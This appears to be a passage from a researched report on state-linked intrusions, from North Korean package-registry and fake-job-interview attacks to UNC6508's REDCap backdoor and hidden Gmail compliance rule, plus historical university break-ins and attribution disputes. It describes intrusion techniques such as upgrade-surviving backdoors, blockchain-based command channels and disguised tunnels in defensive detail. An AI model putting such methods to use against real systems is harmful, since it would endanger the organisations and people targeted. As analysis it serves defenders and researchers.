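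The resemblance alone does not show that the same group was responsible, because by June anyone could have read Saayman's account and copied the method. Microsoft had better evidence. The intruders installed a second backdoor on some infected computers, and Microsoft had seen Sapphire Sleet use the same backdoor and servers in earlier campaigns. Two days after the attack, Microsoft attributed the campaign to the group with high confidence.

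The first program the intruders installed checked web browsers for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. It also copied the browsing history, listed the other programs on the computer and waited for further instructions. Microsoft says the intruders reserved the second backdoor for high-value targets. It let them take full control of a Windows computer and keep it after a restart. The automatic search for wallets therefore also helped them decide which victims to pursue themselves.

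#### Rust

Two months later, on 20 August, an intruder took over the account of a maintainer who published packages for the programming language Rust. *North Korean Hackers Tied to Rust Supply Chain Attack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the intruder altered three of the packages, arrayref, internment and append-only-vec, adding to each a dependency whose name imitated that of a legitimate package. Rust packages can run a script while a developer compiles a program, so the malware could infect a computer even if nobody ran the finished program. It looked for browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and developers' secrets.

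Wiz found arrayref in roughly 75% of the cloud environments that run Rust programs, but most of those environments would have had an older, harmless version. The Rust Security Response Team removed the altered versions and revoked the maintainer's credentials.

Wiz connected the attack to North Korea within hours. The servers were set up like those in the Mastra and axios attacks, and the malware communicated with them in the same way, down to particular web addresses. Wiz described this as a substantial overlap with operations that others had attributed to North Korean groups, so its attribution depends on theirs being correct.

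### Fake job interviews and PolinRider

Some North Korean groups pose as recruiters and write to developers directly, often on LinkedIn, about a well-paid remote job. After a friendly exchange, the fake recruiter sends a small project containing malware and asks the candidate to fix a bug or add a feature as a test. The candidate has to run the project to do this. A candidate who is secretly looking for a new job may take the test on a work laptop and be slow to tell the employer that something odd happened.

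Unit 42 described this method in 2023 and named it Contagious Interview. The fake employers can look convincing. In 2025 the security firm Silent Push found that one, BlockNovas, was a registered American company, and the FBI seized its website. In *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026), The Hacker News lists two more fake hiring sites, AccuraSoftHire and HuntRole.

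The malicious code may be in one of the project's dependencies or in a file disguised as a font. It may also be in automatic tasks that the code editor Visual Studio Code can run when someone opens the project's folder and agrees to trust it. In that case, even a candidate who only wants to read the code before running it can infect their computer.

The PolinRider campaign uses developers' computers to infect other people's projects. Researchers consider it a smaller operation that runs alongside Contagious Interview, which provides the initial access. The intruders steal a developer's GitHub token and use it to add malicious code to every repository the developer can change. They keep the original dates, so the additions look old. The campaign may have started as early as February 2025, and by November 2026 it had poisoned more than 7,600 repositories.

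The malware also looks for the developer's coding tools, such as Visual Studio Code, Cursor and GitHub Desktop, and alters the ones used most often. Deleting the infected project would then not be enough, because the malware would start again when the developer opened their editor.

In November the security firm SafeDep described a Python version of the malware that was in 375 public repositories belonging to 260 accounts. This version gets its instructions from Ethereum, a public blockchain. It reads the latest transaction that a certain wallet has sent to itself, then decodes and runs a program hidden there. That program reads a second wallet to find the address of the intruders' server. Nobody can delete an Ethereum transaction the way a hosting company can shut down a server, and the intruders can change the instructions by sending a new transaction. They also leave a permanent public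 record, much as ShadowCloud's operators did on GitHub.

SafeDep found no sign that this version had spread through npm or PyPI. The count of 7,600 repositories is also a poor guide to the number of victims, because some may have many users and others may never be opened again.

### Theft or espionage?

Most of the evidence suggests that these groups want money. The script in debug and chalk stole from cryptocurrency wallets, and the malware in the Mastra and Rust packages searched for such wallets. Amazon considers the four npm attacks financially motivated, and Microsoft says Sapphire Sleet's main aim is to steal cryptocurrency. North Korea needs the money because sanctions restrict most of its trade. American officials say it spends part of the proceeds on nuclear weapons and missiles, according to Defense One.

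Attackers can steal much more through a developer's access to company systems than from the developer's own cryptocurrency wallets. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed a North Korean group that it calls TraderTraitor. The thieves used a malicious project to infect the laptop of a developer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. They then used the laptop to get into Safe's cloud account and change the web page on which Bybit's staff approved a transfer.

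Thieves who want to rob a company this way have to study its code and staff much as a spy would, so it is hard to tell thieves from spies by what they read. Microsoft says that Sapphire Sleet also seeks technology and intellectual property related to cryptocurrency trading, which could help North Korea build a trading platform or rob one. Unit 42 says that North Korean groups use package registries mainly to get into companies' networks, whereas criminals spread worms and take whatever they find. This is evidence that the North Korean groups are interested in companies, but it does not show what they want once inside.

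The intruders could have copied source code. A GitHub token that lets someone change a private repository normally lets them read it too, so PolinRider's operators could probably read any private code their victims were working on. The Mastra intruders could have copied any file on a computer they fully controlled. Yet neither Amazon nor Microsoft describes anyone using these packages to steal government, military or scientific secrets. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a security company may never see what an intruder does months later with a stolen password.

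The better evidence of espionage comes from related operations. The intruders at 3CX, whom Mandiant linked to North Korea, were reportedly interested in the defence sector as well as cryptocurrency. In October 2025, ESET reported that Lazarus had used fake job offers to attack three European defence companies, some of which make drones or drone parts. ESET thought the group was probably after designs and manufacturing know-how. The victims received a document and a doctored program for reading it, instead of a coding test.

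## How did one group spy on medical research institutions for more than a year?

UNC6508, a group that Google links to China, stole passwords from a survey tool at a North American medical research institution and later made the institution's email system send the group copies of messages. Whitsell and colleagues trace the intrusion from September 2023 to November 2025 and found the same malware at several other organisations in the United States and Canada. The wider campaign targeted hospitals, universities, military health institutions, professional bodies and health regulators, whose combined research budgets total billions of dollars. Lyons (2026) reports in *PRC-linked spies hid inside medical and military networks* that, according to Google analyst Luke McNamara, all the intrusions followed the same pattern.

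### September 2023: the REDCap server

REDCap (Research Electronic Data Capture) comes from Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. Hospitals often leave it open to the internet so that patients and colleagues elsewhere can reach it, according to *REDCap on the Internet* by Censys, a company that scans the internet. In June 2026, Censys counted about 8,500 exposed REDCap servers, of which just 1.18% appeared to run the latest version. But Censys couldn't tell when each version had come out, according to SecurityWeek, so some of the others may have been only slightly behind.

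Google never confirmed how UNC6508 got into the institution's server. The best guess is that the intruders used an old copy of REDCap left running beside the new one, since they probed for such copies at several organisations. REDCap received critical fixes in 2023 for flaws that let an outsider run code on the server, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs told Security Magazine that hospitals have a reason to keep old versions, since ongoing studies may depend on them.

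Some later accounts stated the guess as fact. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Important Security Update*, for example, told REDCap users that the attacker got in through outdated installations. Google doesn't explain why it couldn't settle the question, but many institutions would have deleted their logs from September 2023 long before anyone looked.

Administrators could have found the likely weak point by listing every REDCap version that outsiders could reach, but the list would not have revealed the break-in. Once inside, the intruders collected passwords for the database and for service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people. They also added a web shell, a page on the server that let them upload files and return later. Comparing the server's files with a clean copy of REDCap should have exposed that page.

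### December 2023: INFINITERED

About three months after the break-in, the intruders installed malware that Google calls INFINITERED. They had written it specially for REDCap and hid it by adding code to existing REDCap files.

When an administrator installed a new version of REDCap, one part of the malware's code copied the malware into the new version's files. Upgrading, the normal way to remove a flaw, therefore also reinstalled the backdoor. The malware could do the same on some servers that institutions rent from Amazon.

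Another part recorded the username and password of anyone who logged in. It encrypted them with REDCap's own encryption and stored them in the database table where REDCap tracks login sessions. An administrator who glanced at the table would have seen more scrambled text among the ordinary entries.

The backdoor ran every time anyone opened a REDCap page. It checked for a specially marked cookie, which is text that a browser sends with a page request. If it found one, it decrypted the text and carried out the command inside. The intruders could use these commands to collect and then delete the stored passwords, search the database, and copy files to or from the server. To someone watching the network, each command would have looked much like a researcher opening a page.

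All of this depended on features that REDCap needs to work, so administrators could not block them. The useful check was again to compare the installed files with a clean copy, and to do it from another machine because, as Calderone pointed out, nobody can rely on an infected server's own checks once the malware controls its upgrades. Google published a detection rule that searches REDCap's files for the malware. trackr.live's *UNC6508 Exfiltrated Through a Gmail Compliance Rule* adds that administrators must search the database separately for the stolen passwords. Google advises updating REDCap, removing every old version and scanning for INFINITERED. The trackr.live article also recommends rebuilding a compromised server from a trusted source, which seems wise because the malware was designed to survive updates.

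### After September 2024: an administrator's account

The intruders collected passwords for more than a year before using them to go deeper into the institution. One set of credentials also worked for an administrator's account on the institution's wider network. Whitsell and colleagues describe the credentials as "overlapping", which suggests that somebody had used the same password in both places. The intruders could log in as the administrator, so they didn't need to exploit another software flaw.

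Requiring a second proof of identity would probably have stopped the intruders. Whitsell and colleagues recommend a phishing-resistant form of it for all administrator accounts, and different passwords for different systems. An alert for administrator logins from unfamiliar devices might have revealed the intruders. An alert for foreign logins would not have, because they connected through a hijacked Asus router and used only American internet addresses, part of a relay network that hid their location.

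It isn't clear how much the account let them do. As trackr.live notes, Google refers to the account in several ways and never says it had the highest level of rights over the email system. The account did have enough rights to change how the system handled everyone's mail.

### The "Patroit" rule

Many organisations use content compliance rules to control what their staff send by email. A hospital might block messages that contain patient numbers, or archive a copy of every message about a lawsuit. The administrator lists words or patterns and chooses what the system does with a message that contains one. By default, the rule applies to everyone in the chosen part of the organisation.

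The intruders created a compliance rule named "Patroit", presumably a misspelling of "patriot". It sent a blind copy of each matching message, incoming or outgoing, to a Gmail account they controlled, so the correspondents could not see the extra recipient. The intruders had obtained the account from a service that creates accounts in bulk, and they used it for nothing else. Google had not previously seen a China-linked group use compliance rules this way.

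Most checks for stolen email would have missed it. Security staff commonly look for forwarding rules in individual mailboxes, malware on laptops, or unusual traffic leaving the network. But this rule was outside the mailboxes, and Google's servers made the copies, so there was nothing suspicious in any of those places.

Administrators could find the compliance rule in their audit log, which recorded its creation, its name and the part of the organisation it covered. According to trackr.live, the log format in use at the time did not include the search terms or the destination, so someone would have had to open the rule to see the personal Gmail address, an odd place to send an official archive. Organisations usually create few such rules, so checking each one is practical.

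The log format has been changing since then. Google warned that saved searches based on the old format would stop working after August 2026, but did not say whether they would produce an error or find nothing. An institution that wrote a search in response to the June report therefore needs to check that it still works.

### What do the search terms reveal?

The rule contained nearly 150 search terms, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026). Most of the terms related to defence and technology. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North America* lists AI, drones, offensive cyber research, naval assets, diplomatic bodies and military command units among their subjects. Google also mentions American military operations in the Indo-Pacific.

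Some terms identified people or organisations rather than subjects. McNamara told Lyons that some matched any message to or from a large defence company, while others were the email addresses of particular people at smaller, more specialised companies. The list also included phone numbers. Several terms were misspelled, which led Google to think somebody maintained the list by hand.

This is a strange list to use at a medical institution. The institution may have done military work or corresponded with people who did. Or the intruders may have used much the same list at many organisations without tailoring it. Google thinks the breadth of the list may mean the intruders also had targets outside medicine.

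The medical terms included the names of research facilities and one mosquito-borne disease, chikungunya. Google links that term to an outbreak that began in Guangdong province in southern China in July 2025. If the outbreak prompted the term, someone was still working on the list in the second half of 2025, nearly two years after the break-in. But the French island of Réunion had a larger outbreak that year, so interest in the virus was not limited to China.

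The search terms show what the intruders wanted, but not what they got. A rule that matches a defence company's address will copy an invitation to the company's recruitment fair as well as a discussion of a drone contract, and a rule that matches a term nobody uses will copy nothing. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Whitsell as saying the group was "attempting to gather" information on these subjects, a more careful claim than UT Austin's statement that the stolen material covered medical research, defence and infectious disease. Google disabled the Gmail account that received the copies after discovering it, but its report does not give the number of messages or describe their contents.

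The search terms could also make the theft look smaller than it was, because the rule covered only email. The intruders had been able to search the REDCap database and copy files from the server since at least December 2023. Whitsell and colleagues say the intruders also searched stored files for strategic keywords, but do not say whether the intruders took clinical data.

### How long did the intrusion last?

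Press accounts give several different lengths for what seems to be the same intrusion. Google dates it from September 2023 to November 2025, about 26 months. That agrees with Security Affairs' *China-linked actor spent two years inside medical research networks*, which says the group stayed hidden for more than two years.

Columbia University Irving Medical Center calls it a "nearly two-year" campaign. That would be right if counted from the installation of INFINITERED, about 23 months before the last known activity. Google's phrase, "more than a year", is accurate but easy to misread. In the report, it refers to the time the intruders went undetected before they used the stolen passwords to enter the internal network.

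UT Austin's figure of 14 months doesn't match the start and end dates in its own article. The intruders reached the administrator's account more than a year after September 2023, so they could have held it for roughly 14 months at most. The mail rule can't have run for longer than that, and it may have run for much less, because Google does not say when the intruders created it.

The date of discovery is less certain. CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that's been lurking in networks undetected* says Google discovered the group in late 2025, whereas Lyons and SecurityWeek both say early 2025. Google might have found the group at another victim first and discovered this intrusion in November. If Google knew about this intrusion in early 2025, the intruders went undetected for closer to 16 months and remained active for months after Google found them.

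### How firm is the link to China?

Google has "high confidence" that UNC6508 was responsible, but UNC6508 is only its label for a threat cluster. It cites overlapping infrastructure, the repeated use of INFINITERED on REDCap servers and the choice of medical and defence targets. These are good reasons to think that one group carried out the intrusions, but the first two are weak evidence of which government it works for.

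The published case that China was responsible depends mostly on what the intruders were looking for. Google considers their priorities consistent with China's interests and with past Chinese espionage. McNamara also said their methods were broadly consistent with those of Chinese-linked groups, according to The Straits Times. China would very plausibly want this material, but Russia and North Korea would also like to know about American operations in the Indo-Pacific. The public evidence is weaker than in the ShadowCloud case, where the operators' working calendar pointed to mainland China. Google may have better evidence that it hasn't published.

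There is also little earlier work to check the attribution against. CyberScoop reports that UNC6508 does not overlap with any other publicly known group. Whitsell said there was some evidence of a large group with several teams, but that Google had not confirmed it. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

### Which institutions were affected?

Google has not named the victims or said how many there were. In February, it had reported that UNC6508 attacked a research institution in the United States in late 2023 (The Hacker News, 2026). That is probably the institution in the June report, since the tool, the malware and the dates match. Google notified the victims it identified, but Whitsell told CyberScoop that they were probably "only a fraction" of the total. Several suspected cases were still under investigation in June, and Google expected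 the group to remain active.

The University of Nebraska Medical Center has disclosed a REDCap intrusion with a similar start date. According to its *Notice of REDCap data security incident*, someone had unauthorised access to the system from 20 September 2023 to 3 February 2026. The university took REDCap offline after learning of a flaw in the software in February 2026. Its investigators could not determine whether the intruder had looked at any of the personal information in the system. The university named no culprit, and trackr.live notes that a matching start month does not establish a connection to UNC6508. The access also continued for more than two months after the last activity that Google reported at its unnamed institution.

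## What other intrusions into universities and research institutes are on record?

In August 1986 an accounting program at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California failed to balance because someone had created an account without a billing address. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer working on the laboratory's computers, found that an intruder had broken in, and he and his colleagues watched him for most of a year instead of shutting him out. Stoll (1988), in *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, reports that the intruder attacked about 450 computers, mostly at military sites and defence contractors, and entered more than 30. The laboratory did no classified research, and the intruder used it mainly to reach other computers, where he searched files for words such as "nuclear" and "norad". Technicians traced his calls to a city in West Germany, but he always disconnected before they could find the individual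 telephone. Stoll's team therefore planted fake memos about missile defence, and the intruder spent over an hour reading them, which gave the technicians time to finish the trace. The caller, Markus Hess, and his accomplices had been selling what they found to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. A West German court convicted him of espionage in 1990 and gave him a suspended sentence.

### Papers: the Mabna Institute

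Unlike Hess, who wanted military secrets, the Mabna Institute, a company in Tehran, mostly wanted material that university libraries already held. In March 2018, American prosecutors charged nine Iranians connected with the company. According to the Justice Department's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*, two of them founded it in about 2013 to help Iranian universities steal access to foreign scientific collections. By December 2017, the group had allegedly broken into accounts at 144 American universities and 176 in 21 other countries, and copied 31.5 terabytes of data. Prosecutors say it did this for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which gathers intelligence for the Iranian government, and for paying customers.

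The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Sealed Indictment* describes the group's method. Members first looked up what a professor had published, then wrote to the professor in the name of an academic at another university, praising a recent article and linking to some others. The links led to a copy of the login page of the professor's own university, at an almost identical web address. The professor would assume that the system had logged them out and type in their password again. The group sent such emails to more than 100,000 professors and got into 7,998 accounts.

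Many of the fake pages imitated a library's login page. A library login is useful because it opens all the journal databases the university pays for. Hassold (2018), in *Testimony of Crane Hassold*, told a committee of the US Congress that he had linked nearly 800 phishing attacks on more than 300 universities to one group. Hassold, an analyst at the security firm PhishLabs, named it Silent Librarian. The group's emails had nearly perfect grammar and ended with the library's real contact details, and the sender's name varied by country, such as "Shinsuke Hamada" for a Japanese university. Hassold thought Silent Librarian was likely the Mabna Institute, partly because one of the accused men probably ran a website that sold the stolen logins.

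Two other websites sold stolen material and library access inside Iran. Megapaper sold copies of articles and books, and Gigapaper let customers use a professor's account to browse a foreign library. Shmuel Gihon, an analyst quoted by Higher Ed Dive, called the IRGC an anchor client of the company rather than its sole owner. This makes it hard to say how much of the campaign was espionage. The IRGC may have wanted some of the material for weapons programmes, but Iranian students could have bought the same material for their coursework.

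The published figures also probably overstate the size of the theft. Prosecutors list journals, theses, dissertations and electronic books among the stolen data, which take up a lot of space but aren't secret. They also say that American universities spent about $3.4 billion to obtain and access the material. An article attached to Hassold's testimony presents this sum as the universities' loss, although they still had everything they had paid for. The actual harm included the expense of investigating the break-ins and, at some universities, the loss of access to journal databases after the thieves had downloaded too much.

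The charges didn't stop the group. Within three weeks Hassold had found 27 new fake pages aimed at 20 universities. In August 2026 prosecutors brought a wider case, described in the Justice Department's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026). It names eight more people and raises the number of foreign universities to 178, but still puts the university campaign between 2013 and at least December 2017. Most of the new allegations concern attacks on companies and government bodies. Iran rejected the original charges, and no court has tested either set of charges.

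### Personal records: the Australian National University

On 4 June 2019 the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra announced that an intruder had accessed personal data going back 19 years. WeLiveSecurity (2019) reported that the data belonged to an estimated 200,000 people and included tax numbers, bank details and passport details. Four months later the university published a 20-page account of the intrusion, unusually frank for a victim, that revised the estimate.

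The intrusion began on 9 November 2018 with an email to a senior member of staff. The recipient was away, according to the Illawarra Mercury, and a colleague only previewed the message. Nobody clicked on a link or opened an attachment, but the preview was enough to send the recipient's login details to addresses outside the university. The intruder also got into the recipient's calendar and used it to write more convincing emails later.

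iTnews' *ANU hackers built 'shadow ecosystem' to stay hidden for six weeks* follows the university's account of what came next. The intruder moved from a web server to an old machine that held trial software and was due for retirement in 2019. Unfortunately it could reach much of the university's network. Over two days the intruder turned it into a base, which the university calls an "attack station", and used it to collect passwords from passing traffic. From there the intruder got into the systems that hold personnel, finance and student records, and copied data with a custom program that kept the details out of the logs.

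On 30 November a routine firewall change happened to cut the intruder off from this base. The intruder was still erasing evidence there, and much of what the university knows comes from the traces that remained. The intruder took two weeks to get back in and set up a second base, then emailed 40 IT staff with powerful accounts and obtained a few passwords. Other staff noticed and shut the second base down, but they treated it as an isolated event, so nobody looked for the rest of the intrusion. A general search of the network found suspicious traffic the following April, and investigators confirmed the theft on 17 May.

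The Australian National University gives the dwell time as about six weeks, but this counts only the period when the intruder was most active. The theft was discovered 189 days after the first email.

#### How much did the intruder take?

In June the university didn't know which records the intruder had copied, so it assumed the worst and reported all 19 years of records as affected. By October its investigators knew how long the copying had lasted and had incomplete figures for the volume of data. They concluded that the intruder had taken "much less" than 19 years' worth. Millhouse, in *Report Reveals Data Breach was “a Diamond Heist”*, puts the amount at roughly 700 megabytes, about the capacity of a CD, or 0.035% of the databases concerned.

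The small volume of copied data, 700 megabytes, doesn't show that the intruder took records on only a few people. Divided among 200,000 people, it leaves room for about 3,500 characters each, more than enough for a name, date of birth, bank account number and tax number. The university could not recover the copied files because the intruder had wiped logs and disks, Computerworld reported.

#### Who was it?

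The university did not name a culprit and said it could not rule out organised crime. It estimated that a team of five to fifteen people had carried out the intrusion. Michael Shoebridge of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, told the Illawarra Mercury that China was the most likely suspect, since many ANU students go on to government jobs and a foreign intelligence service could use their records to put pressure on them. His argument gives a good reason why a state might want the data, but it rests only on motive. The university found no sign that anyone had sold or misused the data, which makes ordinary thieves somewhat less likely.

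There is better evidence about what the intruder was after. The intruder could have reached research files but went straight to the personnel and student systems, and investigators found no sign of interest in anything else. They thought a search for other data would have left some trace, despite the wiping. The university's security chief suspected that the intruder "didn't get what they wanted", because the intruder lost access twice and may not have understood the university's names for its data.

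### Unpublished results: COVID-19 and a nuclear institute

Early in 2020, many governments badly wanted unpublished research on COVID-19, which, unlike most journal articles, they could not simply buy. According to American prosecutors, a Chinese contractor named Xu Zewei told an officer of the Shanghai State Security Bureau on 19 February 2020 that he had broken into a research university in southern Texas. Three days later, they say, the officer told him to open specific mailboxes belonging to virologists and immunologists who were studying COVID-19, and Xu later confirmed that he had the contents.

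The bureau belongs to the Ministry of State Security, one of China's intelligence services. The Justice Department made the charges public in July 2025, after Italian police arrested Xu in Milan. The department also accuses him and another man, Zhang Yu, of taking part in the Hafnium attacks on Exchange email servers in 2021. Those attacks hit a second Texas university. American officials say the whole Hafnium campaign, not just Xu's alleged part in it, targeted more than 60,000 American organisations and got into over 12,700 of them.

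Unlike most attributions, these charges include dated exchanges between an intruder and the officer supervising him. If they are genuine, the exchanges establish who employed him. They may also be tested in court. Italy extradited Xu to Houston in April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, while Zhang remained at large. Cluley (2026) reports in *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges* that Xu pleaded not guilty and that he says the Italians arrested the wrong man. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of fabricating cases against Chinese citizens.

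Even if prosecutors prove all of this, they won't have shown how much China gained, because the public charges don't describe what was in the mailboxes. Vaccine work was only a few weeks old in February 2020, so the researchers' email may have contained more plans than results.

Other governments went after the same research, or stand accused of it:

- In July 2020 American prosecutors charged two other Chinese men, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, with a decade of hacking, partly for the Ministry of State Security. On COVID-19, the indictment says they looked for weaknesses in the networks of companies working on vaccines, tests and treatments. It doesn't say that they stole any of that research.
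- The same month Britain, Canada and the United States said that APT29, a group they link to Russian intelligence, had targeted vaccine developers in all three countries. Britain's NCSC thought it "highly likely" that the group meant to steal research. The agencies named no victims, and Russia denied involvement.
- In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, which approves medicines for the European Union, disclosed that intruders had got into documents about COVID-19 vaccines. Some of the documents appeared online in January, and the agency said that somebody had altered part of the correspondence in ways that could damage trust in vaccines. *De Volkskrant* later reported, from unnamed sources, that Russian and Chinese spies had each broken into the agency. The agency itself accused no government.

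The European case is the only one of these in which some of the stolen material became public. It also suggests a different aim, since a state trying to copy a vaccine would have had no reason to doctor and publish the emails.

#### The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute

South Korea's state institute for nuclear research, in Daejeon, designs reactors and studies nuclear fuel. On 14 May 2021, an outsider got into its internal network through a flaw in the VPN that staff use to connect remotely. The institute noticed on 31 May, blocked the IP addresses involved and updated the VPN software.

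The public learned of the intrusion on 18 June, when Ha Tae-keung, an opposition member of parliament, said that 13 unauthorised internet addresses had connected to the institute. IssueMakersLab, a South Korean research group, had linked one of them to Kimsuky, a North Korean group. The institute had at first told reporters that there had been no hack, but it then admitted the intrusion and apologised.

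In July South Korea's National Intelligence Service told lawmakers that the institute had been exposed for about 12 days to a group it presumed to be North Korean. By the lawmakers' account, the service did not think that the most sensitive technical data had leaked. It published no technical evidence for either statement. One matching internet address is weak evidence. The service may well have had more, and North Korea has an obvious interest in reactor designs, but outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. The claim that the most sensitive data did not leak deserves at least as much caution, because it came after the institute had issued a false denial.

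### China's accusations against the NSA

The Chinese government has made two of the most detailed accusations of spying on research institutions, both against the NSA and about institutions in Xi'an.

#### Northwestern Polytechnical University

Northwestern Polytechnical University works on aircraft, spacecraft and ships, much of it for the Chinese military, and the United States has restricted exports to it since 2001. In June 2022 the university said that foreign hackers had sent phishing emails to its staff and students. That September, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 published reports that blamed the NSA's hacking unit, then known as Tailored Access Operations.

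According to the reports, the intruders used 41 tools and hid behind 54 relay machines in 17 countries. They allegedly took network passwords, the settings of important equipment and data about how the network ran. The Chinese report says the unit stole 140 gigabytes in its operations against China as a whole, though news stories often said the NSA took that amount from the university.

The investigators published several kinds of evidence for their attribution:

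- **Tools.** They found 16 tools identical to ones that the Shadow Brokers, an unidentified group, had released in 2016 and 2017 and that experts widely accept as the NSA's. Another 23 were about 97% similar.
- **Working hours.** About 98% of the activity fell between nine in the morning and four in the afternoon on the American east coast. There was none at weekends or on American holidays such as Memorial Day.
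- **Language and mistakes.** The operators used American English settings, and an error message exposed the name of a folder that also appears in the leaked NSA material.

As with ShadowCloud, the hours and holidays together point to an office in one country, here the United States, but don't identify the employer. The tools could identify it, but anyone has been able to download the leaked ones since 2017, so an identical copy is good evidence only if the intruders used it before the leak. The 23 near-matches might be newer versions that only the original developers could easily have written, which would make them better evidence. An outside analyst would need the files to judge that.

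Another firm could find the ShadowCloud commands in public repositories, whereas the records from Xi'an belong to the accuser. Dakota Cary of the American security firm SentinelOne argued in *China's Cyber Revenge* (2024) that Chinese accusations of this kind rely heavily on leaked American documents and seldom include the technical evidence that Western firms publish. He traced the increase in such accusations to July 2021, when the United States and its allies blamed China for Hafnium. Cary's employer sells security products and competes with Chinese firms, but anyone can check whether the Chinese accusations include technical evidence.

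The NSA gave no substantive public reply. The accusation is plausible, since the agency's own documents show that it broke into Huawei. In 2013 Edward Snowden also told the *South China Morning Post* that the NSA had hacked Tsinghua University in Beijing, which runs one of China's main research networks. He said it had entered at least 63 computers and servers there on a single day that January. A Chinese university with military contracts is the sort of target a foreign intelligence service would choose. The NSA was more likely than not responsible, but the published evidence does not prove it.

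#### The National Time Service Center

The centre, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, keeps and broadcasts China's standard time. Banks, power grids and telephone networks rely on such signals to synchronise their systems. On 19 October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long campaign against the centre, and China's national computer emergency team published a technical report.

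The report divides the campaign into three stages. From March 2022, the intruders used a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to spy on more than ten staff members, taking their contacts, messages, photographs and locations. From April 2023, they used login details stolen from a phone to enter the centre's computers, usually in the early hours, Beijing time. Between August 2023 and June 2024, they deployed 42 tools inside the network and tried to reach the system that produces high-precision time signals. China says it stopped them before they reached it.

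Part of this account has some independent support. The report connects the phone attacks to Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones that Kaspersky discovered on its own employees' phones and disclosed in June 2023. Kaspersky's findings show that somebody was using such an attack at the relevant time, but not who it was. The company never named a culprit, although Russia's security service blamed the NSA. The Chinese report also compares one of the 42 tools with DanderSpritz, a program from the Shadow Brokers' leak. As in the university case, the comparison would be far more useful if others could repeat it.

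The NSA said it neither confirms nor denies allegations about its operations. The American embassy in Beijing didn't address the details and called China the most active cyber threat to American networks. That claim, even if true, has no bearing on whether the NSA broke into the time centre.

The most serious part of the accusation is the suggestion that the United States was preparing to disrupt Chinese infrastructure. The described activity is equally consistent with that and with ordinary spying on a laboratory that makes very accurate clocks, which are useful for navigation and missiles. American officials face the same difficulty when they find Chinese intruders in a power company, because the early stages of espionage and sabotage look much alike.

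### Contacts and opinions: TA415

In July 2025, shortly before US and Chinese officials met for trade talks in Sweden, people who work on US-China relations received emails asking for comments on draft sanctions legislation. The sender posed as John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee that deals with competition with China.

The security firm Proofpoint attributed the emails to TA415, its name for a threat cluster that overlaps with APT41. Proofpoint's *Going Underground* (2025) describes a series of such emails sent in July and August to American government bodies, think tanks and academic organisations. Some impersonated Moolenaar, and others appeared to be invitations from the US-China Business Council, a trade association. Almost all recipients specialised in trade, economic policy or international relations.

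A link in the email led to a password-protected archive on an ordinary file-sharing service. The password made it harder for automatic scanners to look inside. Opening the file in the archive displayed a damaged PDF, which would look like a harmless mistake, while a script ran in the background. The script set up a remote tunnel in Visual Studio Code rather than installing a conventional backdoor. The tunnel is a genuine feature that lets developers work on a distant computer through Microsoft's servers. The intruders could use it to read files and run commands, and to a network administrator the traffic looked like that of a programmer working from home. The script also sent the intruders a list of the files in the user's folders and restarted itself every few hours.

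Proofpoint based its attribution on the targets and on links to servers and methods the group had used before. In 2020 American prosecutors charged employees of Chengdu 404, a company in south-western China, over attacks by APT41, so TA415 may be another case of contractors working for the state. China's embassy in Washington said it opposed all cyberattacks and objected to accusations made without solid evidence. Proofpoint reported attempts but no confirmed thefts, and nobody has published how many recipients opened the file.

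An email that appears to come from a senior politician works on scholars because many hope politicians will ask for their advice. Turning down the request, or phoning the politician's office to check it, could feel rude. The intruders also asked for advice, which policy experts give every day. North Korean groups have made similar requests without using malware. In 2022 Daniel DePetris, a foreign affairs analyst in the United States, received an email that seemed to come from the director of 38 North, a research programme on North Korea, commissioning an article. Reuters reported that the sender was probably a North Korean spy who wanted to know what he thought. Security software would not have detected a theft, because DePetris would have written the article himself.

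### How do the cases compare?

| Case | What the intruders mainly sought | What they are known or alleged to have got | Public basis for naming a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mabna Institute | Papers and library access | 31.5 terabytes, much of it published | Indictments, untested |
| ANU | Personal records | About 700 megabytes, contents unknown | None from the university |
| Texas university | Unpublished COVID-19 research | Contents of researchers' mailboxes | Indictment; one accused in custody |
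| Korean nuclear institute | Probably reactor research | Unknown | Statements by the intelligence service |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | Probably military research | Passwords and network data | Government report, files not public |
| National Time Service Center | Staff data and access to timing systems | Phone contents and login details | Government report, files not public |
| TA415 | Experts' files, contacts and views | Unknown | A security firm's analysis |

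The Mabna Institute allegedly took about 45,000 times as much data as ANU's intruder did, but the smaller theft could easily have done more harm. A university can still use a paper after someone has copied it, but a former student can't change a stolen date of birth. If that student now works in a defence ministry, even a twenty-year-old record of their family's emergency contacts may help somebody approach them.

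The value of unpublished research depends on how soon its owners would have published it. Virologists shared their findings unusually fast in 2020, so a spy who read their email may have seen those findings only a few weeks early. A reactor design can stay secret for decades. This is one reason the South Korean case could matter more than the COVID-19 thefts, though it lasted only 12 days and received much less attention.

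Contacts are the hardest to value because their main use is in the next intrusion. ANU's intruder read one person's calendar and used it to deceive others. The time centre's staff allegedly lost login details and address books. A mailbox can contain all four kinds of material, and what an intruder searches for in it is often the best clue to their aim. UNC6508 and Hess left their search terms behind, but in most of these cases nobody outside the investigation knows what the intruders looked for.

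## Have states broken into AI laboratories or targeted AI researchers?

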